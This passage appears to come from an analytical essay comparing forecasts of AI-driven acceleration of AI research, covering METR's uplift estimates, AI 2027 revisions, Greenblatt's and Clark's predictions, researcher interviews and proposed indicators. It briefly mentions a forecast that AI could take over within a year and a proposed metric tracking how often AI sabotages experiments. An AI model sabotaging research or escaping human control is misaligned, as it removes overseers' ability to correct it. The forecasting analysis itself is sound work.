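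By August, AI Futures Project had a method that measures feedback directly. It takes the coding uplift from AI, subtracts one, and assumes the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the remainder's doubling time at five months, and the uplift needed to replace human coders at 20. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the uplift would reach 20 in about May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date would be November 2027.

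Three months later, METR's report surprised Lifland and colleagues. They write that even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The actual speedup was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They had been most wrong about early feedback. They had lowered their estimate of it the previous winter, but their original scenario was closer than the revision.

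On other measures, the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent. The scenario predicted a score of 85 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the prediction. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, so the date still depended a good deal on the build-out.

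The harshest comparison is in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which uses OpenAI's and Google's figures for the length of real internal tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. The AI 2027 scenario implied horizons more than 110 times as long at both companies, and extrapolations from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long. This is strong evidence against any forecast that treats benchmark horizons as a measure of real research work. It is weaker evidence against early feedback, because people can divide long projects into pieces that AI can manage. Naam's figures also leave out Anthropic, where the evidence of acceleration is strongest.

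No milestone in the sequence has a confirmed date yet. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is based on about a year of data from one company, and the forecasters have revised their estimate by years twice within twelve months.

Paul Christiano's forecast has also changed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. This fits his older argument for gradual feedback better than it may seem, because he had expected each doubling to come faster than the last once AI did most of the work.

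### Odds on a threefold acceleration

METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute about acceleration rather than a milestone. The respondents were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments on other subjects. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would multiply by as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent.

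When forecasters assumed that AI outdid human researchers on month-long projects, the superforecasters' median probability that the pace would triple rose to 18 percent, the figure that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, but the experts' rose only to 20.5 percent. Few participants expected even this level of ability to triple the pace. The experts did think a tripling more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. This is roughly what the build-out-first model predicts, though some superforecasters doubted that the pace would triple even then.

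The question stays open until the end of 2028. METR's later estimate of 1.9 times at Anthropic is below three, but its baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, and Todd notes that Epoch AI found a faster trend from early 2024. If progress in that baseline period was already 1.5 times (an invented figure) as fast as in 2018 to 2024, then 1.9 times that pace is 2.85 times the older one. The increase would still have to last two years. On this evidence 8 percent looks too low and 20 percent probably does too, but neither number deserves much weight, because there were 18 participants and the outcome depends on a hypothetical panel's judgment of how valuable each model is.

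### Greenblatt's speed-up for 2026

Ryan Greenblatt's expectation can be checked sooner. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which he estimated from AI's effect on labour. According to Todd, Greenblatt thought in the spring that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain they reported. Todd calculated that a 1.6-fold gain would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula for research gives a similar result. A 1.6-fold rise in labour speeds up software progress by about 30 percent, and if software supplies two thirds of all progress, the total rises by about 20 percent.

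If METR's main estimate is right, his range was too low even on Tadepalli's stricter accounting. The result would fall in or near his range only on METR's lower estimate. The forecast may have been wrong about timing as much as size. Lifland and colleagues consider a path in which AI's contribution grew exponentially from 1.2 times in May to 1.7 in November. On that path, the average over the whole year was about 1.35, barely above his upper figure.

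By the same formula, a true fourfold uplift would multiply the total pace by about 1.8, close to what METR found. Forecasters had good reason to discount the staff's own reports, because developers in METR's 2025 trial had badly misjudged their own speed, but doing so here probably led them to miss a real change.

Greenblatt had also underestimated how unevenly AI would improve. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check at around 20 times its horizon on METR's tests. He had expected a factor of about four. In the previous year's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he had thought that full automation before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough that broke the trend. That claim is still untested, because METR found an acceleration but no full automation.

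### Clark's forecast of an AI that builds its successor

In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. He did not expect this in 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* also gives a figure of 30 percent by 2027. Clark helped found Anthropic, so he has close knowledge of the subject and a financial interest in it, though he says he relied mainly on public evidence.

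He based the number on many benchmarks taken together. On CORE-Bench, which asks AI to reproduce the results of published papers from their code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9 to 64.4 percent in 16 months. AI did less well on PostTrainBench, which asks it to fine-tune small models. The top systems scored 25 to 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for the versions human teams made.

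Clark concedes that AI cannot yet invent radically new ideas, but thinks it may not need to. He argues that most progress comes from making a working system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The history of algorithms only partly supports this. Two changes account for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured. The smaller came from methodical experiments, but the larger was the Transformer, the kind of idea Clark treats as rare.

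His forecast for 2026 was right, according to the public record so far, but it was the easiest part to get right. His benchmarks also mostly test engineering, while AI's weakest results are in choosing and judging research. The 60 percent figure is his own informed judgment and isn't calculated from the benchmark scores.

### What researchers expected

Surveys of opinion have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. One exception is a survey, cited by Lifland and Kokotajlo, in which forecasters expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81 percent.

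One forecast may already have come true years early. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Todd inferred from Anthropic's capability index that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of about six hours at that reliability in the spring of 2026. If that length doubles every four months, it would reach eight hours within two months. But Todd's estimate is indirect, and Naam's figures suggest that the same AI would do much worse on work inside a company.

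Interviews give less precise forecasts but more of the reasoning behind them. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed the 25 researchers who agreed, out of 182 invited, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

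Seventeen interviewees described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up coding, then handles parts of research under human direction, and finally runs the whole cycle. Beyond that point their predictions diverged. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear route to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Limits on computing power came up in 11 interviews and limits on data in five.

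The interviews contain both models of AI progress. One company researcher described a "bootstrapping level", reached when an AI model can evaluate its own answers, after which human time would stop limiting progress. Another objected to the "all or nothing view" and thought the change would be much more gradual. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

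The record to late 2026 fits the part of the path that the models share well, since AI has taken over most of the coding while people still direct the research. It is too early to tell which model is right about what comes after. One participant had suggested watching for a tenfold uplift to researchers. A year later, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about twelvefold, which would meet that milestone, but nobody can confirm the figure.

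It was harder to predict how companies would handle their best models. Of the 20 respondents who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep AI that can do research for internal use, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. By late 2026 the leading companies were doing both, selling strong models while using stronger ones internally. The sample was small and not random, and one author developed the categories alone, so the counts are better evidence of the range of views than of how common each view is.

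### Indicators that could separate the models

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Four concern only whether people can still supervise the research, for example how often AI tries to sabotage an experiment. These four matter for safety but provide little evidence about whether capability build-out comes before recursive self-improvement or overlaps with it.

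Several of the other measures would rise under either model. AI's scores on research benchmarks should improve whether or not AI is changing the pace of progress. The share of research spending that goes to computing rises when AI replaces staff, but it also rises when a company buys more chips. A fall in the number of researchers would be striking, but it might come only after feedback had been strong for years.

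The measures in the table are more useful, provided that someone tracks the pace of progress alongside them.

| Measure | If feedback builds up early | If feedback waits for a threshold | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Speeds up as AI does more of the research | Keeps to its trend until AI does nearly all of it | Better data and larger experiments also affect it |
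| Trials comparing people, AI, and people working with AI | People with AI pull ahead of people alone, well before AI can work unaided | AI adds little until it can work unaided | Skilled participants are expensive, and test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Researchers' time, recorded by software | Time moves from coding to planning and checking, and progress speeds up | Time moves in the same way, but progress doesn't speed up | Privacy |
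| AI's part in major decisions, such as which training runs to start | Progress speeds up while people still make them | Progress speeds up only once AI makes them | Companies must agree on what counts as a major decision |

The first measure comes closest to a direct test. Suppose AI did half of a company's research while staff and chips kept growing as before. If algorithmic efficiency then grew ninefold each year, twice the old pace on a logarithmic scale, the overlap model would have strong support. If it still only tripled, early feedback could be too weak to matter, or it could be offsetting harder research, as may have happened with chip design. The trials in the second row would then be needed to check how much people could have done alone.

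*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported on its contributors' productivity, AI's role in development and the resources AI uses. OpenAI has reported how fast it runs experiments, how its researchers use coding agents, and how often people have to step in on tasks of different lengths. Neither company has proposed a level of these measures at which it would limit automation, although Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the pace of progress.

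Anthropic's redactions from METR's report include the figure that would help most, the pace of algorithmic progress. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report these gains as an industry-wide total, which would protect each company's methods. But a total would also hide the contrast between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and outsiders would need each company's figures to learn whether heavier use of AI explains it.
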